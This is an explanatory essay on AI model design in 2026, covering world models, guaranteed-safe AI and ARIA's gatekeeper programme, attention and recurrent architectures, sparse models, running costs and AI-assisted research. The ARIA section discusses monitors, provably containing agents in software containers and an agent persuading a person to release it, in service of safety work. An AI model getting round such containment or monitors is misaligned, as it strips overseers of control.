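LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the funding of his start-up, AMI Labs, at $1.03 billion, and Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) described it as a seed round, the first money a start-up raises. Few companies with so much money have bet so openly against language models. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

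The research results are mixed. Tech Times reported that papers from LeCun's circle in May gave theoretical support to JEPA's training target but showed that current world models were brittle. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* (Cadot, 2026) covers a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in October. They say it shows that a small, well-trained model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up for useful tasks, it would weaken the case that capable AI has to be large. It wouldn't show that the guardrails work, because that would require a test where a capable planner has something to gain by getting around them.

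### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a stricter standard with three components. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can produce a proof that a failure is impossible or a reliable upper limit on its probability.

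For example, suppose a heating controller halves any error in a room's temperature each minute, while draughts change the temperature by at most one degree a minute. The specification requires that the error never exceed four degrees. If the error starts at two degrees or less, halving it leaves at most one degree and draughts add at most one more, so after a minute it is still at most two. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so this short check shows that the error always stays within the specification.

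If someone opens a window and the draughts reach three degrees, the error can climb towards six. The proof is still valid, but its model no longer matches the room. Under the proposal, world models should therefore overestimate what could go wrong wherever possible. A model only has to describe the parts of the world that matter to the specification. But each added precaution makes a proof harder to find, and a model that allowed for every conceivable disturbance would permit no guarantee at all.

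The safety claim depends on the model, the specification and the verifier, so the AI can be any network. Today's language models could write the controller and search for the proof. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a small program that people trust can check it easily. It doesn't matter whether the AI that found the proof was honest.

Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm precisely enough for general use. A programmer can define what it means for software to read outside its permitted memory, but nobody has a comparable definition of manipulating a voter or weakening a democracy. Supporters can start with systems whose failures are easy to define, and limit how much the AI may increase the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This approach is sound for power grids and software, but it doesn't cover the open-ended conversations and projects that most people use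 AI for.

### What ARIA has delivered

The largest test of the approach is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. David Dalrymple started it in 2024 to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let powerful AI affect the world only through outputs with verified guarantees. He hoped a working example would persuade others to require gatekeepers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, which together should produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA intended to spend a further £18 million on the machine learning.

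ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. It later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continued. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, explained the change in a revised plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The £18 million went into tools for checking AI's work. ARIA also acknowledges that events had disproved one of its original assumptions, that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available.

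The programme has therefore produced theory, early tools and some models of particular industries, but no gatekeeper. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in 2027.

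Ammann acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. The new plan includes tools that search for unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors that raise an alarm when the real world stops matching the model. In the heating example, the monitor would detect the open window.

Some of the cybersecurity work aims to contain AI agents, which could also make today's agents safer. A proof that an agent can't get out of its software container would hold for any neural network inside it. The proof would cover only the routes out that the specification describes, so it wouldn't rule out an agent persuading a person to let it out.

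## Whether designs have converged, and on what

Cannell sees the similarity between designs as a sign that engineers are close to the best one, while Hooker attributes it to shared tools. How similar the designs are depends on whether we compare the networks' overall plan, the details of their layers, or the patterns that form inside them during training.

### The outline that open models share

The best public record covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Attention Mechanism Distribution* (Raschka, December 2026) counts the designs of 138 models in Raschka's gallery. Of these, 96 save memory with grouped-query attention or a close variant. Another 36 use latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values before storing them. Only four mainly use the original form of attention, and one of those is GPT-2 XL from 2019. One model, xLSTM 7B, has no attention.

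Many of these models also contain other kinds of layer. Raschka lists 23 that mix in delta layers or similar linear attention, and nine with Mamba-type layers, which are recurrent. Nearly a quarter of the models therefore carry some fixed-size state from token to token. In 46 models, some layers attend only to nearby tokens while others can attend to the whole text. The categories overlap. Qwen3.5, for example, appears under both grouped-query attention and delta layers.

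The gallery is one person's selection. Raschka explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that he draws a diagram when he works through a new model report, and that he covers only language models and the language parts of multimodal systems. He counts models rather than families, so Qwen models account for 13 of the 96 with grouped-query attention. The count shows that developers of language models agree on the outline of a design, but not that language models beat other approaches to AI, which the gallery leaves out.

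The agreement is also weaker evidence than 138 separate discoveries would be, because developers copy each other. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined Hugging Face's widely used software library, which contains reference code for most open models. Of the 48 language-model architectures added in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Meta's Llama. In 2023, only two of 15 did. Part of the rise comes from a change in how the library's programmers write code, and Türkoğlu could not separate this from an increase in copying. Still, Cannell's argument works best when searches are independent, as evolution and engineering are, so ten companies that start from Llama provide much less evidence than ten that reach the same design on their own.

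Other researchers look at the same models and see the opposite of convergence. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 releases from 14 model families. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 mixed different ways of handling earlier text. Nine of 25 did in the next two years, and 17 of 27 did in 2026. (This count is broader than hybrid models, because it includes models that only alternate between local and global attention.) Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, conclude that designs are diversifying. They also compared 11 of the best open models of September 2026, including these six:

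| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | How the layers handle earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | Ordinary grouped-query attention throughout |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 60 layers see nearby tokens, 10 see everything |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 3 ordinary attention layers, 57 sparse ones |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Sparse latent attention |
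| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Three recurrent layers for each attention layer |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Three recurrent layers for each attention layer |

In sparse attention, each token attends to only a selected few earlier tokens. All 11 models keep some way to look up individual earlier tokens, and five have recurrent layers. The plainest design is still competitive. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its model was the best or second-best open-weight model on most coding and agent tests when it came out, but was well behind on the hardest science questions.

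Developers agree on a large network of stacked layers, trained to predict text and using at least some attention, but they increasingly disagree about how much attention it needs.

### What is known of closed models

The strongest models are closed, and their developers publish little about the architecture. Some of the same companies have also released open models, which their closed models may resemble. In Raschka's gallery, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 4 and xAI's Grok 2.5 all use grouped-query attention, and the first two also mix local and global layers. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, a closed family, described it as a mixture-of-experts transformer.

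This suggests that closed models share the general outline, but a company may well keep its best ideas out of its open releases. The best open models also lag behind closed ones. When Moonshot announced K3, it acknowledged that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Kimi, 2026). Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that gap comes from architecture and how much from data, training methods or computing power.

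### Kimi K3 and the return of recurrence

Kimi K3 shows that designs can differ considerably within the shared outline. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a recurrent method called Kimi Delta Attention, and only 24 use the latent form of ordinary lookup. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the model as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion weights compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

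A delta layer keeps a table of numbers, S, that links keys to values. When a new token arrives with key k and value v, the layer first looks up what the table returns for that key, r = Sᵀk. It then adds part of the difference between v and r, so S becomes S + βk(v − r)ᵀ, where β sets how strongly to write. For example, if the table returns 4 for a key of length one, the new value is 10 and β is one half, the table will return 7 for that key the next time. The layer also lets old contents fade. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that Kimi's version fades each row of the table at its own rate, while the earlier Gated DeltaNet uses one rate for a whole attention head.

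The table never grows, so K3 needs a growing cache in only about a quarter of its layers. With K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot switched those layers, 24 in total, to a form of sparse attention that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. A small learned component picks at most 2,048 earlier tokens for the model to read at each step, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. Any earlier token can still be picked at a later step, so the cache must hold all of them, and the method reduces reading and arithmetic but not storage.

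Other developers have adopted the same parts. AliceAI-Foundation's developers tested Kimi's delta layers against Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion weights. Kimi's layers lowered the prediction error by about 0.02 and raised maths scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, so the developers used them, with one full-attention layer for every three of Kimi's. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese company, combines Kimi's layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, much as K3.1 Pro does.

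Attention and recurrence seem to do different jobs in these models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) concludes that the recurrent layers help work out what the model should look for, and the attention layers then find it. Theory also supports keeping some attention. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), adding even exponentially more linear layers for each full-attention layer brings only marginal gains.

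Experience so far fits that result. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, which replace attention entirely, have stayed below 15 billion weights, and that there is limited evidence that they handle long texts well. This could change, since few companies have spent much on training a large model without attention.

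K3 fits Cannell's prediction that capable AI would need more recurrence, but developers added recurrence mostly to process long texts more efficiently, not to support long trains of thought. Raschka describes most of K3's new components as efficiency measures. K3's recurrence is also a limited kind that suits GPUs. The update rule is simple enough for a GPU to process many tokens of training text in parallel, which older recurrent networks did not allow. Information passes from one token to the next within a layer, but later layers don't send signals back to earlier ones the way regions of the brain constantly do.

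### Why MiniMax changed its mind twice

The Chinese company MiniMax built its Text-01 and M1 models as hybrids, returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025, and adopted sparse attention for M3 in 2026. In explaining the return to full attention, the company was unusually frank about what can go wrong.

MiniMax (2025) reported that its small hybrids matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but that larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The company designed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not be sure that the test would still predict performance in a bigger model or that the hybrid had no other hidden weaknesses.

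The software was also immature. A recurrent state is harder to store in few bits because it is more sensitive to rounding. Recurrent layers also needed new methods for speculative decoding and for reusing the stored results for the start of a conversation, which saves operators money. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax had not achieved that saving in practice.

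MiniMax also took a model that it had partly trained with full attention and restricted some of the attention to nearby tokens. Performance fell as texts got longer. The company thinks that the attention patterns for finding and copying earlier text form early in training and hardly change afterwards. A developer who wants an unusual architecture may therefore have to choose it before the expensive part of training starts.

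MiniMax called the technical problems with forms of attention that need less compute solvable, and expected the benefits to emerge as texts grew longer. Some readers still took the post as proof that these forms of attention had failed. tscholak (2025), whose team builds hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new layer that divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small index scores every earlier token, gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token, and picks 16 blocks, always including the current one. Ordinary attention then reads only those blocks, which hold 2,048 tokens, the same number as in K3.1 Pro. In a test with a 109-billion-weight model, this performed about as well as grouped-query attention. For texts of a million tokens, it cut the arithmetic for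 attention by a factor of 28.4 and made generation 7.6 times faster. Attention reads roughly 500 times fewer tokens at that length, but the arithmetic falls by much less because the index still has to score every earlier token.

Lai and colleagues kept the standard attention formula partly to reuse existing software and hardware, which is the kind of lock-in Hooker describes. But MiniMax also used standard attention for a reason unrelated to chips, which was that its hybrid reasoned less well. Moonshot has since built a much larger hybrid that performs very well, so the weakness was probably specific to MiniMax's version.

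### Text diffusion

Text-diffusion models depart most clearly from the shared outline, because they change the order in which words are written. Such a model predicts all the blanks in a passage at once, keeps the predictions it gives the highest probability, and repeats this until the passage is complete. In "The capital of France is Paris", for example, it might fill in "France" and "Paris" first and words like "of" and "is" later.

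Diffusion eases the memory bottleneck because the model can fill in several tokens each time it reads its weights. In 2025 the start-up Inception Labs reported over 1,000 tokens a second on an ordinary Nvidia H100 with Mercury, a diffusion model for writing code. The advantage shrinks when an operator serves hundreds of users together, because the processor is already busy with arithmetic. Diffusion also makes caching harder, because a token's keys and values can change whenever the model fills in another token elsewhere in the passage. The model then has to recompute them or reuse the old ones.

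In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight diffusion model from scratch and found it competitive with Llama 3 8B. It was also better at recalling a poem's lines in reverse, which is hard for models that learn only to write forwards. This is good evidence that next-token prediction isn't the only workable method. But the model was still a transformer, and it learned from a huge amount of text in much the same way. If diffusion replaced next-token prediction, AI would still be a large network that learns from data, though people would have to rethink any safeguard that relies on reading the output in order.

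### How much the design matters at equal compute

If many designs worked about equally well, agreement on one would be weak evidence that it is the best. Company announcements rarely show which design is best. Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as its predecessor, K2, but the company changed the training methods and data along with the architecture. Türkoğlu checked 40 randomly chosen technical reports and found 73 claims that something in the architecture or training was new. Only 19 of those claims came with a test that changed that one thing and kept the model size and data the same.

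In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 20 versions of a 1.2-billion-weight transformer, including an unmodified baseline, on the same text with the same settings. The baseline averaged 48.3% on 12 tests. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only two versions that were clearly better. The better of the two scored 49.2%, and the other failed to train at 3 billion weights. Five versions were clearly worse, and the worst scored 32.2%, even though its error in predicting text was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's.

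One of the five, attention residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. It scored 42.2%. Moonshot uses the same idea in K3 and reports small but consistent gains. Zhao and colleagues used one variant and did not tune the settings for each version, which may explain the difference. Their results show that the standard transformer is hard to improve by changing one part, but a change that fails with standard settings may still work for a developer who adjusts everything else to suit it.

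Zhao and colleagues left out recurrent designs. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two 1-billion-weight models trained on the same 160 billion tokens. One was a hybrid like Qwen3.5, and the other, like OLMo 3, mixed full attention with layers that attend only to nearby tokens. The hybrid averaged 46.3 on general tests, against 40.5 for the other model, and scored 57.0 against 36.1 on a test of finding information in long texts. However, Wang and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the hybrid and reused them for the other model, which also received about 16% less computation, so the hybrid may well be better, but probably not by this much.

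The gap between transformers and older designs is much larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, as Kaplan and colleagues had done in 2020. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The gap grows as models improve, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it was about 77-fold for the large training runs of 2017. When they removed four later improvements from a modern transformer, the loss of efficiency was about the same at every size.

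All their models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the larger figures are extrapolations, and they did not test newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM. But they counted operations instead of time, so GPU speed can't explain this gap either. This result is the strongest evidence that the transformer's success was not pure luck. It also suggests that architecture matters most when a design removes a serious limitation, as attention did with the LSTM's small state. Modern designs that keep some attention differ much less in ability, but they can differ greatly in running cost.

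### Whether networks converge on the inside

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different layouts come to represent the world in the same way. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture, they found the others that the vision model treated as most similar, and checked whether the language model treated the captions of those pictures as most similar too. The overlap was greater for better language models, and the researchers suggested that all good models approach a single statistical representation of reality. But the best match scored only about 0.16, where 1 means perfect agreement.

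*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) reports that two later studies weaken the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić used permutation tests, which measure how similar two networks would look by chance, and found less convergence than the hypothesis predicts. Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison of neighbours with far more data. Agreement was reasonable in small samples but fell substantially with millions of examples. This makes sense because two models can both place a dog closer to a wolf than to a teapot, yet differ on which of a thousand similar dogs is the closest match.

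Qiao and colleagues instead compared what models write, which allowed them to include closed models. They gave 10,000 questions to 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and used another network to turn each answer into a list of numbers. Newer models' answers tended to be closer to those of other families, with a correlation of about −0.5 between release date and distance. Family resemblance remained strong, and for 21 of the 32 models, the most similar model came from the same family.

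The questions came from public tests, and many have one right answer. Better models would therefore give more similar answers even if they had nothing else in common. GPT-2, the oldest model, was also by far the most different, which may account for part of the trend. Companies also train their models on much of the same text. The models' outputs have grown more similar, but that is weak evidence that the networks work alike inside.

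Direct comparisons of mechanisms would be more informative. Qiao and colleagues cite a comparison of a transformer and a Mamba model in which most of the features identified occurred in both. The two models also used structurally similar circuits to continue repeated patterns. If such results hold for larger models, some of what a network learns depends more on its data than on its architecture.

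### Predicting activity in the brain

Today's language models are brain-like in the loose sense by definition. Cannell's stronger evidence was that their internal activity can predict recordings from human brains. In a typical study, volunteers read sentences in a scanner, and a language model processes the same sentences. The researchers fit a simple formula that predicts the brain's responses from the model's internal numbers, then test it on sentences they had set aside.

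*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models in this way. In some recordings, the best transformers predicted almost all the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) tested models from 125 million to 30 billion weights and found that the match improved steadily with each doubling in size, by around 15% in total.

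Part of language models' early success at predicting brain recordings came from how researchers split the data. Brain recordings change slowly, so two measurements taken a moment apart look alike whatever the person is reading. If the data is split randomly, one of them may be used to fit the formula and the other to test it, and the formula can then score well just because the two were taken close together. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) showed that, with random splits, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than language models did.

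Later work also casts doubt on the effect of scale. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training. Larger models have more internal numbers to fit to the recordings, and once the researchers corrected for this, size no longer reliably predicted a better match. The match improved mainly while models were learning the rules of language. It was less closely related to knowledge and reasoning, and its link with next-word prediction weakened once models became better than people at that task.

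We would expect this if models and brains share some ways of representing language because both have to process it. It doesn't suggest that models grow more brain-like in general as they become more capable. It also doesn't suggest a shared mechanism, because transformers predict brain activity well without any recurrence.

### The strict senses of brain-like

Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm and inborn drives matter most, and there has been little convergence on either. Developers still train the weights with backpropagation and normally freeze them before release. A hybrid's recurrent state changes as it reads, a little like short-term memory, but it resets for the next conversation. In reinforcement learning, the rewards come from graders and tests outside the network, whereas a person's hunger, fear and curiosity come from circuits in the brain and go on working throughout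 life.

Neuromorphic hardware is the other test of the strict sense. Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, a neuromorphic research chip from Intel. They reported up to three times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU, with half the energy. That gain is useful for battery-powered devices, but K3 has about 7,500 times as many weights, and a large model would need very many such chips exchanging signals quickly.

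Other researchers have imitated the brain's signals. Neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, and otherwise stay silent, which saves energy. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 and 76 billion weights, by converting an existing transformer and training it further. They reported results close to those of ordinary open models, with about 69% of the signals at zero. The models ran on GPUs, which gain little from silent neurons, so the energy savings were estimates. Because they started from a trained transformer, their work shows that a network can be made to signal more like a brain after it has learned, but not that a spiking network would have learned as well from the beginning.

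## Whether running costs favour large networks

Today's networks share few of the brain's mechanisms, but running costs could still push developers towards large networks, which is the less specific half of Cannell's forecast. "Large" can refer to a network's total size, which is the number of weights it stores, or its active size, which is the number it uses for each token. The two are the same in a dense model, but in a mixture of experts the total size can be much larger than the active size.

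### Stored weights and active weights

Moonshot's Kimi K3 stores 2.8 trillion weights. In each expert layer, a router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token. Raschka puts the number of weights used for each token at 104 billion, or 3.7% of the total. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, which DeepLearning.AI published before the weights came out, estimated 50 billion, which is 16/896 of the total. The real figure is about twice that because the attention layers, shared experts and other common parts run for every token. By a rough calculation, those common parts hold 55 billion weights and the 16 chosen experts hold 49 billion.

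The active share has fallen sharply. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, used about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights, or 28%. DeepSeek V3 used 5.5% a year later, and Moonshot's K2 used about 3% in 2025. The share may have levelled off since then, as K3's is slightly higher than K2's. Among the models with at least 500 billion weights that Raschka lists from September to November 2026, the share ranges from 2.9% to 6.4%. The largest dense model he lists from those months has 33 billion weights.

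Total size has grown enormously, while active size has not. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion weights for every token, considerably more than K3 uses now. Using only part of a network at a time loosely resembles the brain, where most neurons are silent at any moment. But an idle expert takes up expensive memory, whereas a silent synapse uses very little of the brain's resources.

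### What a sparse model saves

We can see what this design saves by comparing K3 with two imaginary dense models, one with K3's active size and one with its total size. We assume each weight takes one byte.

| Model | Memory for weights | Operations per token | Data read per token, 1 user | Data read per token, 256 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 104 billion weights | 104 GB | 208 billion | 104 GB | 0.4 GB |
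| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 208 billion | 104 GB | 10.8 GB |
| Dense, 2.8 trillion weights | 2,800 GB | 5,600 billion | 2,800 GB | 10.9 GB |

The small dense model fits on one processor with 288 gigabytes of memory, while the other two need at least ten. An operator could keep K3's experts in slower, cheaper memory, but nobody knows which experts a token needs until it reaches the layer, and processing the token would then have to wait while they load.

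For a single user, the processors read no more for K3 than for the small model. With 256 users, they read almost as much as for the dense giant, because each user's token uses its own experts. If the choices are spread evenly, the chance that none of the 256 tokens uses a given expert is (880/896)^256, or about 1%, so the processors read about 99% of the experts in every round. With this many users, reading takes longer than arithmetic for both K3 and the dense giant, so they run at about the same speed.

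K3's advantage returns with much heavier traffic. A Rubin processor can do about 900 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A dense model therefore needs about 460 tokens per round to keep the arithmetic units busy, while K3 needs about 12,000. Above 12,000 tokens, K3 costs roughly a twenty-seventh as much per token as the dense giant. These figures ignore the users' caches and messages between chips. The caches would take up about 2.7 terabytes for 12,000 users with 8,192 tokens each. Sparse models on this scale make most sense for companies with very many simultaneous users.

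### What a model costs over its life

Scaling laws give developers their main reason to build large networks. They describe how the error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add weights and training data. One large model can also serve many kinds of task, and its users share the cost of storing and reading the weights.

Heavy use favours smaller networks. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running the model takes about two. A dense model with N weights, D training tokens and T tokens of later use needs roughly 6ND + 2NT operations over its life. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the results of Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of scaling, and estimated the error as 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

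According to that formula, a model with 35 billion weights can match one with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, if the smaller model trains on 2.6 times as much text. Its training takes 30% more computation, but it then uses 70 billion fewer operations for each token it processes. These savings offset the extra training computation after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A million people who each use 100,000 tokens a day would reach that total in under four weeks.

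Developers have acted on this. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight, while the Chinchilla paper recommended about 20. But extra training can make up for smaller size only up to a point. By the same formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion weights couldn't match the 70-billion-weight one, however much text it was trained on, unless the developer also improved the data or the method.

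GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, was expensive because of its size. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, ten times K3's price, and withdrew the model from its API within five months. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the release was widely seen as disappointing, and companies reportedly thought at the time that larger training runs were no longer worthwhile.

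Developers can also improve a model by training it to reason better instead of enlarging its network, though it then usually writes longer answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two predicted text about equally well before further training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that open-weight reasoning models whose base networks predict text equally well still improve about half as fast as the best open models do overall.

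Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, also makes models cheaper to run. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-weight model trained on answers from its larger model, R1, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. The small model was much cheaper to run than R1, but DeepSeek had to build R1 first. Distillation therefore reduces the need to run large networks much more than the need to train them.

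### Small models inside agents

Nvidia researchers argued for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025). They defined a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical, which in 2025 generally meant fewer than 10 billion weights. Agents make many narrow requests, such as turning a sentence into a database query or filling in a form, which leave most of a large model's abilities unused. The researchers estimated that running a 7-billion-weight model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

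"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" proposes that developers record an agent's requests, group similar ones, train a small model for each group and keep a large model for the rest. For three open-source agents, it estimates that small models could handle 40% to 70% of requests. If 70% of requests went to a model that cost a tenth as much, and the requests were otherwise alike, the bill would fall by 63%.

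The researchers estimated these shares by judgement and did not rebuild the agents to check them. A mistake early in a long job can ruin everything after it, so a request that looks easy may still need a good model. A company with 50 small models might also leave each of them mostly idle, whereas a large shared model stays in use. The researchers acknowledged this last problem but expected better scheduling software to reduce it. Their case is strong for simple requests that arrive in large numbers, and it doesn't require a new architecture, because most of the small models they discuss are transformers or hybrids.

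### Tiny networks that run in a loop

A network with two layers and 7 million weights, about a 400,000th of K3's total, drew attention in October 2025. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, described it in *Less is More* (2025) and tested it on ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

The network keeps a draft answer and a list of working numbers. It updates the working numbers six times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this over many rounds. Because it reuses the same two layers at every step, it can carry out a long calculation with very few stored weights. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first ARC test and 8% in the harder second one, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37% and 5%. xAI's much larger Grok 4 did better than both.

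The result is real but narrow, because the network learned only from puzzle grids, including the worked examples for the test puzzles, and can't hold a conversation or write a program. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, a follow-up from later in 2025, reports that the network solved no puzzles when researchers replaced each puzzle's identifying label with a blank or random one. Part of the network's score came from a vote among its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could solve more than half of the second test.

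Developers have since reused layers in ordinary language models too. Raschka's gallery includes Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle 12 layers three times. It stores 26.4 billion weights and uses 3.4 billion different ones per token, but the repeats bring its computation up to that of a model that uses 5.4 billion. GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion weights, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. Looping makes computation less dependent on the number of weights, so a future model could do more computation without storing more weights. Knowledge is harder to compress this way, since facts have to be stored somewhere.

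### Where past efficiency came from

If costs determine which designs are adopted, we should be able to see which changes saved the most. One earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given ability by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements had reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

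Scale explained much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain at that scale. Chinchilla's better balance between weights and data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they could account for added a factor of 2.6. Together these give about 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. On that measure, the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's rebalancing made up 88% of the total they could explain.

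A small error in the slope would greatly change the factor of 352. It is more certain that large developers gained far more from the transformer than small ones. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about a 20-fold improvement in a decade, less than the improvement from hardware over the same period.

Since the transformer arrived, data seem to have mattered more than design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes, which include the architecture, made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10^19 operations and tested the models on fairly easy questions, so they could have missed a change that only helps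 large models.

Both studies measured training, but many recent changes to the architecture save money when the trained model is run. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the recurrent layers K3 inherited from Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear cut that model's memory use by up to 75% and made its output up to six times faster for texts of a million tokens. But Moonshot also adopted attention residuals, accepting a running cost that Raschka reports is about 2% higher in return for slightly better results.

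### Whether AI research could unsettle the design

A single change of architecture once brought a larger gain than all later refinements combined, so another could too. AI systems that help with research might find it sooner. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, records how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower figure is better.

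In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for the evaluation organisation METR. The test text was part of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further improvement takes more computation than the last.

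AI-assisted research may be part of the reason. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI then also used much more computation, the curve would bend sharply without any help from AI. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

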